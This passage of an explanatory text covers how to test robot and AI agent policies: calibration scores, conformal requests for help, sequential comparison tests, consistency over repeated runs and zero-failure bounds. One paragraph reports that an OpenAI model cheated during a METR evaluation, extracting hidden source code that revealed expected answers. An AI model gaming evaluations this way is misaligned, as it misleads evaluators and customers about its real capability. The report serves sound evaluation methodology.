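- **Action-wise Platt scaling.** Platt scaling fits a curve that converts raw scores into success probabilities, using trials with known outcomes. The usual version fits one curve to the overall score. Zollo and Zemel instead fitted a separate curve for each of the seven dimensions and averaged the results, c = (1/7) · Σ σ(α_d · max p_d + β_d), where σ is the logistic function. They did this because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. With 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing, the separate curves reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

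All these tests took place in simulation, on tasks the models were specifically trained for. The tests do not show that the scores stay calibrated on a real robot or an unfamiliar task.

### Confidence in the action and confidence in the task

A score can have a low ECE and still not tell successful runs from failed ones, like the detector that outputs 3% for every frame. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a predictor that gives every run the same confidence, equal to the average success rate. The table shows results for π0.5, averaged over three LIBERO task sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

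| Predictor in the study by Huang and colleagues | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidence for every run | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear model on internal features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant predictor has the best ECE of the three but ranks runs no better than chance, so a tester should report at least one measure of calibration and one of ranking.

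VLAConf measures how familiar the current situation is and does not use action probabilities, which π0.5 does not provide. Huang and colleagues assigned a random string of +1s and −1s to each step of the successful demonstrations and trained a small network to predict the string from the policy's internal features. For n similar steps, the best prediction is the average of their strings, which has a mean square of about 1/n. A large output therefore means that similar situations were rare in the successful demonstrations. Platt scaling, fitted on runs with known outcomes, then converts the average output into a probability of success.

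The evidence from real robots is much weaker. Over 151 runs on three tasks, VLAConf had Brier scores of 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's overall success rate, which is known only after the runs, would have given better (lower) scores of about 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. VLAConf's scores therefore don't show that it can tell successful runs from failed ones within a task. Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt scaling to each modified version of LIBERO, so the results on those versions don't show that an existing calibration still works when conditions change.

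Action probabilities can also predict failure if the software combines them differently over time. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many bins. Averaging entropy over a whole run hides short periods when it is high. Suppose entropy is 0.5 for 490 steps and 2.0 for the 10 steps in which the gripper misses a mug. The average rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the highest average over any 70 consecutive steps is 0.71. Using the highest entropy at any single step did not work, because successful runs also have brief, harmless peaks.

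Tang and colleagues also gave more weight to steps where the robot reversed direction and to the dimensions that best predicted failure, such as the gripper. On LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, AUROC rose from 0.468 with the plain average to 0.838 with all the changes. Part of the gain may come from run length. If successful runs end early and failed runs continue until time is up, failed runs contain more windows, and the maximum over more windows tends to be higher. Better ranking did not always improve the final decisions. On the set that tests different objects, AUROC rose from 0.542 to 0.793, but accuracy at the chosen threshold fell from 74.4% to 69.2%.

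*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) changes the policy itself. It pairs moments from successful and failed runs of the same task and trains OpenVLA to give higher action probabilities in the successful run. On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 trials, the AUROC for the same summary of the probabilities rose from 0.449 to 0.733. Average task success over three training runs fell from 58% to 55%, although individual training runs ranged from 53% to 58%. A linear model on the unchanged policy's features reached an AUROC of 0.644, and the 95% interval for CalVLA's advantage over it included zero. The linear model does not change the robot's behaviour, so it is the safer choice until larger tests show a clear difference. Retraining the policy would also void the manufacturer's action claim.

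These scores answer different questions, even when they start from the same probabilities:

| Score | Use of task outcomes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average action probability, with or without prompt ensembles | None | Confidence in the next action |
| Action-wise Platt scaling by Zollo and Zemel | Fits the curves | Probability of task success |
| Windowed entropy with tuned weights by Tang and colleagues | Chooses the window and weights | Ranking of runs by risk of task failure |
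| VLAConf by Huang and colleagues | Fits the final curve | Probability of task success |
| CalVLA by Godwin | Retrains the policy | Ranking of runs by risk of task failure |

### Asking for help with a conformal set

A score is useful only if it affects what the robot does. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with a language model that plans in words and uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask a person.

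1. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each of the five labels a probability.
3. The developers do the same for several hundred calibration cases in which a person has marked the right option. The score of each case is one minus the probability of the right option.
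4. Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a cutoff q. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose someone tells the delivery robot to take a parcel "to the meeting room", and the floor has several. The manufacturer has 400 calibration cases and accepts an error rate of 15%. The position in the sorted list is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341. If the 341st smallest score is 0.80, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. If it assigns 55% to room 2.1, 30% to room 2.4 and less than 10% to each other option, two options remain, and the robot asks which room the sender meant. If it assigns 85% to room 2.1 and 10% to room 2.4, only room 2.1 remains, and the robot sets off without asking.

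If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set of options, the robot chooses wrongly only when the set lacks it, which happens in at most 15% of cases on average. As with the perception margin, the error rate can exceed the target for a particular calibration set, so Ren and colleagues choose a stricter cutoff that meets the target for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 calibration cases and a 15% target, the cutoff is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

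The guarantee covers the choice of the next step but not its execution. It assumes that the description of the scene is correct, that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%.

### Guarantees for a sequence of choices

A guarantee for one choice gives little assurance about a task with several. If each of five steps has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, all five are right in only 77% of tasks. The calibration cases also stop being exchangeable with the new ones, because each step changes what the robot encounters next.

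Ren and colleagues solve both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. A task's score is the lowest probability that the language model gives the right option at any step, so a task with probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.80 over four steps scores 0.35. The developers choose a single cutoff from these task scores and apply it at every step. At a cutoff of 0.30, every set in this task would contain the right option. For a 15% error rate, the method guarantees that the set contains the right option at every step in at least 85% of tasks.

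The guarantee holds even though the robot's actions affect what it encounters next, because the calibration tasks cover the situations that arise when all earlier steps were right. In use, the robot encounters only such situations as long as each set contains the right option and the person picks it. If the gripper drops an object or the person answers wrongly, the robot reaches situations that the calibration tasks do not represent, and the guarantee no longer applies.

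Labelling 400 examples took about 4 hours for tasks with several steps, compared with 1.5 hours for single steps. For the delivery robot, the method suits the few choices in a trip that a person could make for it, such as which room or which lift, but not the 600 decisions about speed and direction. The method would need far more data to reach the owner's rate of 1 in 1,000. With fewer than 999 labelled tasks, no usable cutoff exists, so the robot would have to ask every time. To show with 95% confidence that the particular cutoff it chose meets the rate, the manufacturer would need at least 2,995 labelled tasks.

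### Errors against requests for help

A developer can reach almost any success rate by making the robot ask for help more often, provided that people answer correctly. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that both methods chose correct plans equally often, then compared how often each asked for help. They did this on a multi-step task of sorting toy food, with 50 trials per method, and on the single-step kitchen task.

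| Test by Ren and colleagues | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but still asked often. In the kitchen, the model's first choice was right in 62% of trials. A robot that asked only when its first choice was wrong would have reached 87% by asking in 25% of trials, whereas KnowNo asked in 67%. Most of its requests were therefore unnecessary in hindsight, although the robot could not identify them in advance.

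When Ren and colleagues replaced the original language model with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee held because the robot asked for help more often, so the success rate alone would not have revealed that the model was worse.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. In the food test, KnowNo reduced wrong plans from 59% to 24% of trials but requested help in 92%. That is worthwhile if a wrong plan does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a trial with interruptions (0.92 / 0.35). A parcel in the wrong room might easily do the office that much harm, but a slightly slower route would not.

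Low confidence in the task can also trigger requests for help. In 300 runs of π0.5 on one LIBERO task set, Huang and colleagues let an expert policy take over briefly when VLAConf's confidence was low. With help in 10% of runs, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping a similar number of randomly chosen runs raised it only to 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues chose which runs to help by ranking them on their lowest confidence over the complete run, which is not available until the run ends. With help in 30% of runs, success was 92.0%, lower than with help in 10%.

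### Counting only the doubt that would change the decision

A robot using KnowNo asks whenever two options are plausible, even if the choice between them hardly matters. If rooms 2.1 and 2.4 share a parcel shelf, the robot has no reason to ask which room the sender meant. Economists call the expected benefit of an answer the value of information, and by this standard a robot should ask only if that benefit outweighs the trouble of asking.

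*Not All Uncertainty Matters* turns this argument into a rule for a driverless car that can query a large vision-language model on a remote server. The car first plans for a cautious version of the scene, in which uncertain obstacles are larger than they appear. It then samples other plausible positions for the obstacles and plans again for each. The expected planning gain is

gain = average of (J_cautious − J_sampled) / J_cautious,

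where J is the cost of the best plan for a scene, based on departures from the intended path and the effort and smoothness of the controls. The car queries the server only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of the query and the answer would arrive in time.

For the delivery robot, J could be the trip's remaining time. Suppose a trolley may be blocking a corridor. The cautious plan is a 40-second detour, but in 60% of the sampled positions the robot can pass the trolley in 25 seconds. The gain is 0.6 × 15/40, or 22.5%, so it may be worth asking the staff.

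The study compared the rule with querying the server every 5 seconds, using the CARLA simulator. On a 110-metre route with four objects that the car's own detector did not know, the rule needed two queries instead of four and reduced the average time from 24.1 to 22.4 seconds. Lengthening the fixed interval to 5.5 seconds reduced the average to 23.5 seconds, about a third of that improvement, so some of the gain depends on when the queries happen to fall. With one unknown object, the fixed interval was slightly faster. With two, the rule's success rate was more than 6 percentage points higher, but this is a difference of about two runs out of 30.

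These results support choosing when to query the server instead of querying it on a fixed timer. They do not yet show that relevance to the decision is a better trigger than uncertainty in perception, because the study did not test a car that queries the server whenever its perception is uncertain.

The formula also favours speed over safety. If a sampled scene is worse than the cautious version, the difference is negative and lowers the gain, even though learning about that scene might prevent a collision. A measure aimed at safety would subtract the cost of the best plan for each sampled scene from the cost of the current plan, which can never give a negative result.

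### When the right option is missing

The computed value of an answer depends on which scenes and actions the software evaluates. Suppose the robot's list of possibilities for a shape by the lift contains only "coat stand" and "person standing still". Neither changes the plan, so the computed gain from finding out which is correct is zero. If the shape is a child about to run into the corridor, the robot should have slowed down, but the calculation can't show this because the list doesn't include that possibility.

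The driving study has this weakness in two places. The system considers a query about an object only if the car's own detector flags the object as unknown. On the test images, the detector flagged only 61% of its detections of unknown objects, and this figure excludes objects it did not detect at all. The server's advice is also limited to keeping the lane or changing to the left or right, and stopping is left to the car's own planner.

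KnowNo's option E partly addresses the problem of missing options. If none of the four written options is right, E counts as the right answer during calibration, and in use the person can supply a new option. The guarantee then covers cases where the right option is missing, as long as they are as common in use as in the calibration set. It does not cover kinds of omission that first appear after calibration.

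A tester can include cases in which the right option is absent, such as a request for a room that is not on the robot's map. The tester can then report how often the robot asks or stops in these cases, separately from the overall error rate. If 5% of the test cases are of this kind and the robot confidently picks a wrong room in all of them, its overall error rate can still be as low as 5%.

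## Measuring success over whole episodes

A robot can pass every test of perception and action and still fail its task. Only complete trips provide direct evidence that parcels arrive without collisions. Because there are far fewer trips than frames or decisions, a tester must plan and analyse the trips more carefully.

### Failures that develop over a run

Drift is a small error that accumulates. Suppose the delivery robot estimates its position from its wheels' rotation and overestimates every distance by 1%. Between two camera frames it travels 15 centimetres, so the error is 1.5 millimetres, too small for any test of single frames or decisions to catch. After 600 metres without a correction, the estimate is 6 metres off and the robot stops at the wrong door.

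A robot can also get stuck in a loop. It drives up to a closed door, backs away to look for another route, finds none and returns. Each action is reasonable, but the robot never reaches its destination. Some policies stand still. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested policies for two-armed robots. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulation benchmark of 50 tasks for robot hands, counts such stalls separately. When a model called OpenWAM ran out of time, 65% of the runs with progress records showed no new progress after the time by which three quarters of expert runs had finished.

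A small error becomes a failed task when the robot doesn't recover from it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may try again, but a failure can also damage the object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. It helps to measure the error rate and the recovery rate separately. If the parcel slips off the delivery robot on 4% of trips and the robot recovers three times out of four, 1% of trips fail for this reason. Because slips are rare, the tester can start extra runs with the parcel already on the floor to measure recovery.

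Finally, the robot can reach its goal by a forbidden route, such as through a laboratory that is closed to it. A test that checks only where the parcel ends up would count this trip as a success. The tester therefore has to check the whole path against the rules and report violations separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves violations out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe ones.

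### Fixing the rules before the first run

Testers should write down the start conditions, the success rule and the stopping rule before testing, because each can change the result by more than the difference the test is meant to detect.

The start conditions determine how hard the task is. Barreiros and colleagues note that they could raise or lower their success rates just by changing how much the starting positions vary. They aimed for rates around 50%, where differences between policies are most informative. A rate chosen this way does not estimate reliability in use. To estimate that, the tester should draw destinations, times of day and loads at random from the operational profile.

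The success rule must refer to something the tester can observe. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can make all the movements of washing a cup without getting it clean. For a delivery, the rule might require that the parcel is on the shelf in the right room within 15 minutes, and that the robot touched nobody, stayed out of closed areas and needed no help.

People who score runs make mistakes, so the tester should also check the scoring. In the Toyota study, a second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of the runs, and with 6.25% of the answers to more detailed questions. Errors of this size matter little when one policy succeeds in 60% of runs and another in 70%, but, like labelling mistakes in a perception test, they would invalidate a test of a much lower rate, such as 1 collision in 1,000 trips.

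The measured success rate depends on when each run is stopped. In *HandsOn*, OpenWAM completed 29.1% of its runs within the full time limit, but only 8.3% within the time in which three quarters of expert runs finished. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug the right way up more often on real robots than in simulation. The simulator stopped at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end each real run. When Barreiros and colleagues cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's.

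The tester also needs a rule for discarding runs, for example after a power cut. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to find reasons to discard failures after seeing the results. The last rule sets when the whole test ends, either after a fixed number of runs or by a sequential method like those described below.

### Blind and randomised robot trials

The Toyota study applied such rules to real robots. Barreiros and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one works better than a policy trained on that one task alone. They ran more than 47,000 simulated trials and 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 real-world trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

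For each real-world start condition, every policy was tested once, in random order, before the next condition began. This prevents a gradual change, such as fading daylight, from consistently favouring one policy. Between runs, the operator rearranged the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored picture of the intended scene. The operator did not know which policy was running, so expectations could not influence how they set up the scene or scored the run.

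When Barreiros and colleagues combined the results of all tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better. On individual tasks, the difference was often too small to detect, even in simulation with about 200 runs per policy. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks that had been part of its earlier training. With unfamiliar lighting, colours and camera positions, it was better on 10.

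These comparisons apply only to the policies tested. Training again on the same data could produce a policy with a different success rate, and the study did not measure this variation. The variation matters to a developer choosing a training method, but not to a manufacturer that will ship the exact policy it tested.

### The exact interval for a success rate

Suppose the delivery robot completes 18 of 20 independent trips, an observed success rate of 90%. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with this result. It uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell-curve approximation.

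The lower limit L is the success rate at which 18 or more successes in 20 trips would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(20, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i = 18, 19 and 20.

C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i trips out of 20. The solution is L = 0.683. The upper limit U is the rate at which 18 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ C(20, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i = 0 to 18.

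The solution is U = 0.988, so the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. For x successes in n runs, the spreadsheet formulas are BETA.INV(0.025, x, n−x+1) for the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x) for the upper, except that the lower limit is 0 when x is 0 and the upper limit is 1 when x equals n.

The common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 77% to 103% for the same data. Its upper limit is impossible, and its lower limit is 9 points too high. The exact interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. It is often wider than necessary, which is safer in a reliability claim than being too narrow. An owner who cares only about the lower limit can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side, which raises the limit from 68% to 72%.

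More runs narrow the interval slowly:

| Successes | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 30 points |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% | 18 points |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% | 9 points |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 4 points |

The interval around a measured success rate is wider the closer the rate is to 50%. With 50 runs, it is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to Barreiros and colleagues. For rare failures, the upper limit on the failure rate matters most, and supporting a limit of 1 collision in 1,000 trips takes about 3,000 trips without a collision.

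### How many runs it takes to compare two policies

A comparison needs more runs than either success rate on its own, because both are uncertain. For two policies with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of runs per policy is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the mean of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that the test reports a difference between equally good policies at most about 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning that the test detects the specified difference in 80% of cases. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 356 runs per policy, or 712 in total. Raising the power to 90% takes 476 runs per policy. Halving the difference, to 60% against 65%, takes 1,471.

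With 50 runs per policy, a test comparing policies with true success rates of 60% and 70% would detect the difference less than one time in five. Any significant result would also overstate the difference, because the observed gap must be at least about 19 points to reach significance, almost twice the true gap. Barreiros and colleagues warn that, for this reason, many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

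In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a robot try to put a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects present in either 20% or 40% of runs. The policy succeeded in 68 of 100 runs in the 20% condition and 59 of 100 in the 40% condition. Their tests were all inconclusive about whether the distractions made a difference. They estimate that a reliable answer would take about 500 runs per condition if the observed success rates were the true ones.

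### Runs that share a starting condition

All these calculations assume independent runs. Robot tests often break this assumption by repeating a few start conditions. In one test by Snyder and colleagues, a robot folded a towel from 5 starting positions, with 10 runs from each. If some positions are much harder than others, runs from the same position are dependent, much like neighbouring camera frames.

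A standard correction estimates the effective number of independent runs as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of runs per start condition and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same start. If ρ were 0.3, the 50 towel runs would be worth only about 14 independent ones. Ten starting positions with 5 runs each would be worth about 23, and 50 different positions would be worth the full 50. The value of ρ is invented here, and five positions are too few to estimate it well.

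The correction is unnecessary if the claim covers only those five positions. For the delivery robot, many repeats of one route could support a claim about that route, but a claim about the whole building requires many different routes. Trips on the same day also form a cluster, so 712 trips spread over several weeks provide better evidence than 712 trips in four days. A tester can calculate a result for each cluster and base the interval on the variation between clusters.

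### Why stopping at will produces false findings

Checking the results after every run and stopping once the difference is significant inflates the rate of false findings, because every check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. Even when two policies are equally good, the gap between their success counts grows and shrinks as runs accumulate, and a tester who stops at the first significant gap doesn't see it shrink again.

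For large samples, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false finding, but the chance rises to 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. If testing continued indefinitely, a false finding would eventually be certain. Adding 50 runs because the first 50 were inconclusive counts as a second check. In simulations with up to 500 runs per policy, Snyder and colleagues applied Barnard's test, an exact test for comparing two success rates, after every run, and the rate of false findings exceeded the intended 5%.

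### A sequential test for success and failure

A sequential test allows a check after every run by setting a stricter threshold for each one. Snyder and colleagues call theirs STEP, and it works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a limit on false findings, α, and a maximum number of runs per policy, N.
2. Before testing, a computer program considers every possible pair of success counts after 1 run per policy, after 2, and so on up to N. It marks as many pairs as possible as "stop", subject to a limit on risk. If the policies are equally good, the probability of having declared the new one better by run n must be at most α · n/N, whatever success rate they share.
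3. The tester runs both policies, one trial each at a time, and looks up the current counts.
4. If the counts carry a "stop" mark, the test ends with a winner. If the test reaches N runs without one, it ends without a decision.

With an α of 5% and an N of 50, the risk of a false finding is at most 1% after 10 runs and 2.5% after 25. The program also prepares the same test in the opposite direction, in case the old policy is better.

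The table shows how many runs STEP needed on real robots and in simulation. The success rates come from all recorded runs, including those after STEP would have stopped. The limit α was 5% for the real robots and 1% for each simulated task.

| Comparison by Snyder and colleagues | Success rates | Maximum runs per policy | Runs per policy at decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
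| Cleaning a spill with familiar or new objects, real robot | 80% and 28% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, two policies, real robot | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on towel, simulation | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket, simulation | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulation | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

STEP needed 392 runs per policy for the three simulated tasks, compared with 1,500 for a test that used every planned run. Two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578, so STEP needed 32% fewer runs than the slower one. Setting a high maximum number of runs delays the decision only slightly. When Snyder and colleagues raised the maximum from 50 to 500 for the towel task, STEP reached a decision after 23 runs instead of 19.

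A test that stops early identifies the better policy but gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. Even if 8 runs had been planned, 6 successes would give a 95% interval from 35% to 97%. Stopping because one policy is ahead also tends to exaggerate its lead. A manufacturer can use STEP to choose a policy but needs a separate test to support a reliability claim.

### Using partial progress

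A success rate treats a robot that never moves the same as one that drops the parcel at the right door. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to scores between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it updates X by the formula

X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. The method can adjust ξ after every pair, but only on the basis of earlier runs. The test stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

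If the new policy is no better, the factor in brackets averages at most 1, so X does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of X ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the tester checks.

Suppose a delivery has four equal steps, and the new policy completes three while the old policy completes one. Both trips fail, so comparing only successes would leave X unchanged. With progress scores of 0.75 and 0.25 and a weight of 0.5, X grows by a factor of 1.25. Fourteen such pairs in a row would raise X to about 23 and end the test.

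Snyder and colleagues applied several methods to existing data from five simulated and five real tasks in the Toyota study. WSR is an earlier sequential method that also accepts partial scores.

| Method | What it compares | Simulated runs used | Real runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planned runs | Either | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP | Successes | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | Successes | 1,488 | 388 |
| WSR | Partial progress | 604 | 260 |
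| N-SCORE | Partial progress | 598 | 286 |

With partial-progress scores, N-SCORE needed 70% fewer simulated runs and 43% fewer real ones. Most of that saving came from the richer score rather than the new method, since WSR did about as well and needed fewer real runs. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four policies with continuous scores, where it needed 1,419 runs and WSR needed 1,881.

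Partial progress also measures something different from success, since a policy can get further before failing without failing less often. On an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE found a difference in progress after 29 runs per policy, but STEP found no difference in success after 50. For the delivery robot, progress scores could help developers choose between policies, but the owner's claim still has to be based on complete trips.

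The 5% limit means that if a new policy is no better than the old one, the test will declare it better at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that at least 95% of the policies declared better really are, although the main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* uses notation for that stronger statement. If only 10 of 100 new policies are better and the test has a power of 80%, it will find about 8 of them and may also declare 4 or 5 of the other 90 better. At least a third of the policies it declares better would then be no better than the old one.

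### Consistency over repeated runs

Two policies with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose one robot succeeds on 90% of trips to every room, while another always succeeds for nine rooms in ten and always fails for the tenth. If someone sends eight parcels to a randomly chosen room, the first robot has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of delivering all eight, provided the trips are independent. The second has a 90% chance. To tell the robots apart, the tester has to repeat trips to the same room, even though new rooms would provide more information about the average. If a robot succeeds in c of n runs of a task, C(c, k)/C(n, k) estimates the probability that k runs all succeed. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for three runs is 84/120, or 70%. The average of these estimates over all tasks is called pass^k.

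Software agents show a wide gap between occasional and consistent success. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. With three runs per task, its average success rate was 57.6%, and it succeeded in all three on 45.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have succeeded in all three on only 19%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that even repeated runs of one task are often not independent. Vague instructions caused part of the inconsistency. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote them to state the success criteria, the share of tasks with three successes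 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Newer agents have the same problem. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 analytical tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% in all three. Rabanser and colleagues report that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. However, a more capable agent can score as less consistent on one of their measures, (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, because it falls from 1 to 0 when an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time.

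The definition of failure can matter more than sampling error, as a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside that interval. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so they are also a poor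 guide to such long durations. More runs would reduce the sampling error under each rule, but they would not determine how to count cheating, which should be a failure for a customer who forbids such shortcuts.

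## Showing that severe failures are rare

Severe failures are often so rare that a tester observes none, and the evidence is then the number of trips without one.

### The zero-failure bound

If a robot collides on a proportion p of its trips and the trips are independent, the probability of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

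(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the owner's limit of 1 collision in 1,000 trips, the rule gives 3,000 trips and the exact formula 2,995, which is 15 days of deliveries. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the number rises to 4,603.

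If the test includes one collision, the tester needs the n at which the probability of at most one is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For the same limit, n is about 4,740. Two collisions require about 6,290 trips and three about 7,750.

The tester has to fix the permitted number of collisions before the test, just as the stopping rule has to be fixed before a comparison of policies. If a tester plans 2,995 trips but extends the test to 4,740 when there is one collision, a robot with a true collision rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

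A good robot can also fail the test. If its true collision rate is 1 in 2,000 trips, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a collision. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A longer test that permits up to three collisions in 7,750 trips raises the chances of passing to 46% and 99%, so a manufacturer that expects an occasional collision should plan for a test of this kind.

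### The mileage argument for driverless cars

In their 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as one trial. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

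That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% below the human rate:

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
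| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row follows from the number of failures the tester has to observe, (1.96/0.2)², or 96. The last row uses

n = λ · [(1.645 + 0.84) / (λ₀ − λ)]²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the car's. As the two rates approach each other, the required distance grows without limit. For an improvement of 5% in fatalities, it is 215 billion miles.

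The human rate also changes. In 1994 it was 1.73 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have needed only 173 million miles without a fatality to show that it matched that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate a low fatality rate before cars go on sale. Their argument is weaker after release, when a commercial fleet can drive far more miles than a hundred test cars.

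### What 271 million miles can show about fatalities

The taxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is close to 275 million miles, but the 275 million figure assumes no fatalities, and at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars.

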